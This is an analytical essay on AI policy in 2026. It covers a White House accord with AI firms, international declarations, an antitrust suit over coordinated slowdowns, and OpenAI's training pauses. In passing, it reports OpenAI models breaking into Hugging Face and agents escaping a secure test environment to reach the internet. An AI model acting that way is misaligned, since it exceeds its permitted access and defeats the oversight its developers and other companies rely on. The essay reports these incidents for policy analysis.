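Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. A week later, at the United Nations, he again opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win altogether, according to Roll Call. But on 29 September, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.

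The accord is one page long and voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

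In December the companies agreed on the end of 2026 as the deadline for each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

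The details of the accord suggest that incidents prompted it. Its controls are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase fairly describes what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The accord contains nothing about slowing AI development or about the international tools that the pacing statement requested. The official dialogue with China that began in September comes closer, but talks still fall well short of those tools.

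Trump softened his tone that autumn more than his policy. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they kept America ahead of China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Other governments were more willing to make declarations. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, shortly before the Red Lines campaign's year-end deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

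UN Secretary-General António Guterres was persuaded before the events of 2026. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. He credited the warning about as clearly as officials ever do. However, he had wanted more international cooperation on digital technology for years, and a secretary-general can only ask governments to act.

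### Agendas and binding rules

Governments would have discussed AI in 2023 without the letters and statements, because ChatGPT had drawn so much attention to it, but they might not have discussed extinction. Britain offers the best comparison because its officials wrote a plan for regulating AI before either of that year's two main texts came out. The government published the plan on 29 March 2023, the day the press reported the pause letter, and it mentions existential risk only in passing. Seven months later, the prime minister gave a speech about losing control of superintelligence and hosted a summit on the most advanced models.

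The extinction statement was only partly responsible for this change. The meeting of 24 May shows that the subject had reached Sunak's office before the statement came out, and the company heads could have gone on raising it in private. But Sunak, von der Leyen and Guterres all relied on the same sentence, which was short and respectable enough to quote, to justify taking the danger seriously. Without it they would probably have raised the subject later or more cautiously.

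The case that the statements influenced binding rules is much weaker. The EU would have passed an AI Act without them, perhaps with lighter duties for the largest models. They are more likely to have influenced the Californian and New York laws, since both concern catastrophic risk and neither was in preparation before 2023. Even there, the organisations behind the statements contributed more by drafting bills and lobbying for them than by collecting signatures. No country has enacted the pause, the prohibition or the international tools for pacing AI development that the signers requested.

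Incidents had a more visible effect than the letters and statements in 2026, but they came after three years of warnings. If OpenAI's models had broken into another company in 2022, politicians might have treated it as an ordinary security failure. By 2026 they had heard many times that AI might escape human control, and they could choose from demands that others had already written. Nobody can measure how much the earlier warnings mattered. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) attributed that summer's new alarm to the incidents and the AI-made viruses, and listed the employees' signatures separately.

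### The antitrust lawsuit

The statements also led to a lawsuit, which their organisers had not wanted. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would leave subscribers with worse products for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

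The plaintiffs argue that the coordination began to form in July, and they cite as evidence the pacing statement's passage about the "intense competitive pressure" that stops any company from slowing down alone. This part of their case looks weak because the signers addressed the US government, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs themselves do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

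The events of 12 September are more serious. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly express the same opinion have not necessarily made one. If they did, good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court could treat an agreement to build AI more slowly the same way.

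Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also fears AI, and said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He and his clients accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down, and they want competition and individual responsibility to make AI safe. But their lawsuit contains no solution to the race between the companies.

Amodei had foreseen in his essay that antitrust law could be a problem for talks between the companies. He asked for a narrow exemption and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators.

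An exemption could be abused, since companies that are allowed to agree to release less can also keep their prices high. Guidance is less risky, but it would not have stopped this lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators think. A law that covered only specified safety measures and required a government official to be present would address most of both objections. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July is too narrow to cover a slowdown. Until Congress or a court settles the matter, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise its executives against the framework that the state legislators wanted.

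### OpenAI's training pauses

None of the leading companies paused in the six months after the pause letter, but OpenAI did so twice in 2026, on its own.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, while smaller ones continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributed the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to tests suggesting that Astra, an upcoming model, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also linked the pause to the models' escape.

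Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was halting training. OpenAI later wrote that this second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The pacing statement does not explain either decision well. Its signers did not ask their employers to pause, and OpenAI's own safety policy gave it reasons to do so. Within days of the statement, Axios also reported that Altman had blamed the Hugging Face breach for a halt in training. OpenAI would almost certainly have paused without the statement. At most, the statement may have made the decision easier to defend inside the company, where more than 300 people had just signed a text about buying time.

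Commenters whom 刘 quotes suspected that the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and asked how outsiders could check that OpenAI had done the safety work. The marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's expectation that the pause would delay later models when investors were already disappointed by its growth compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The complaint about checking is fair. The pause letter had asked for a pause that was public, verifiable and shared by all the key companies, and OpenAI's August 2026 pause met only the first of these conditions.
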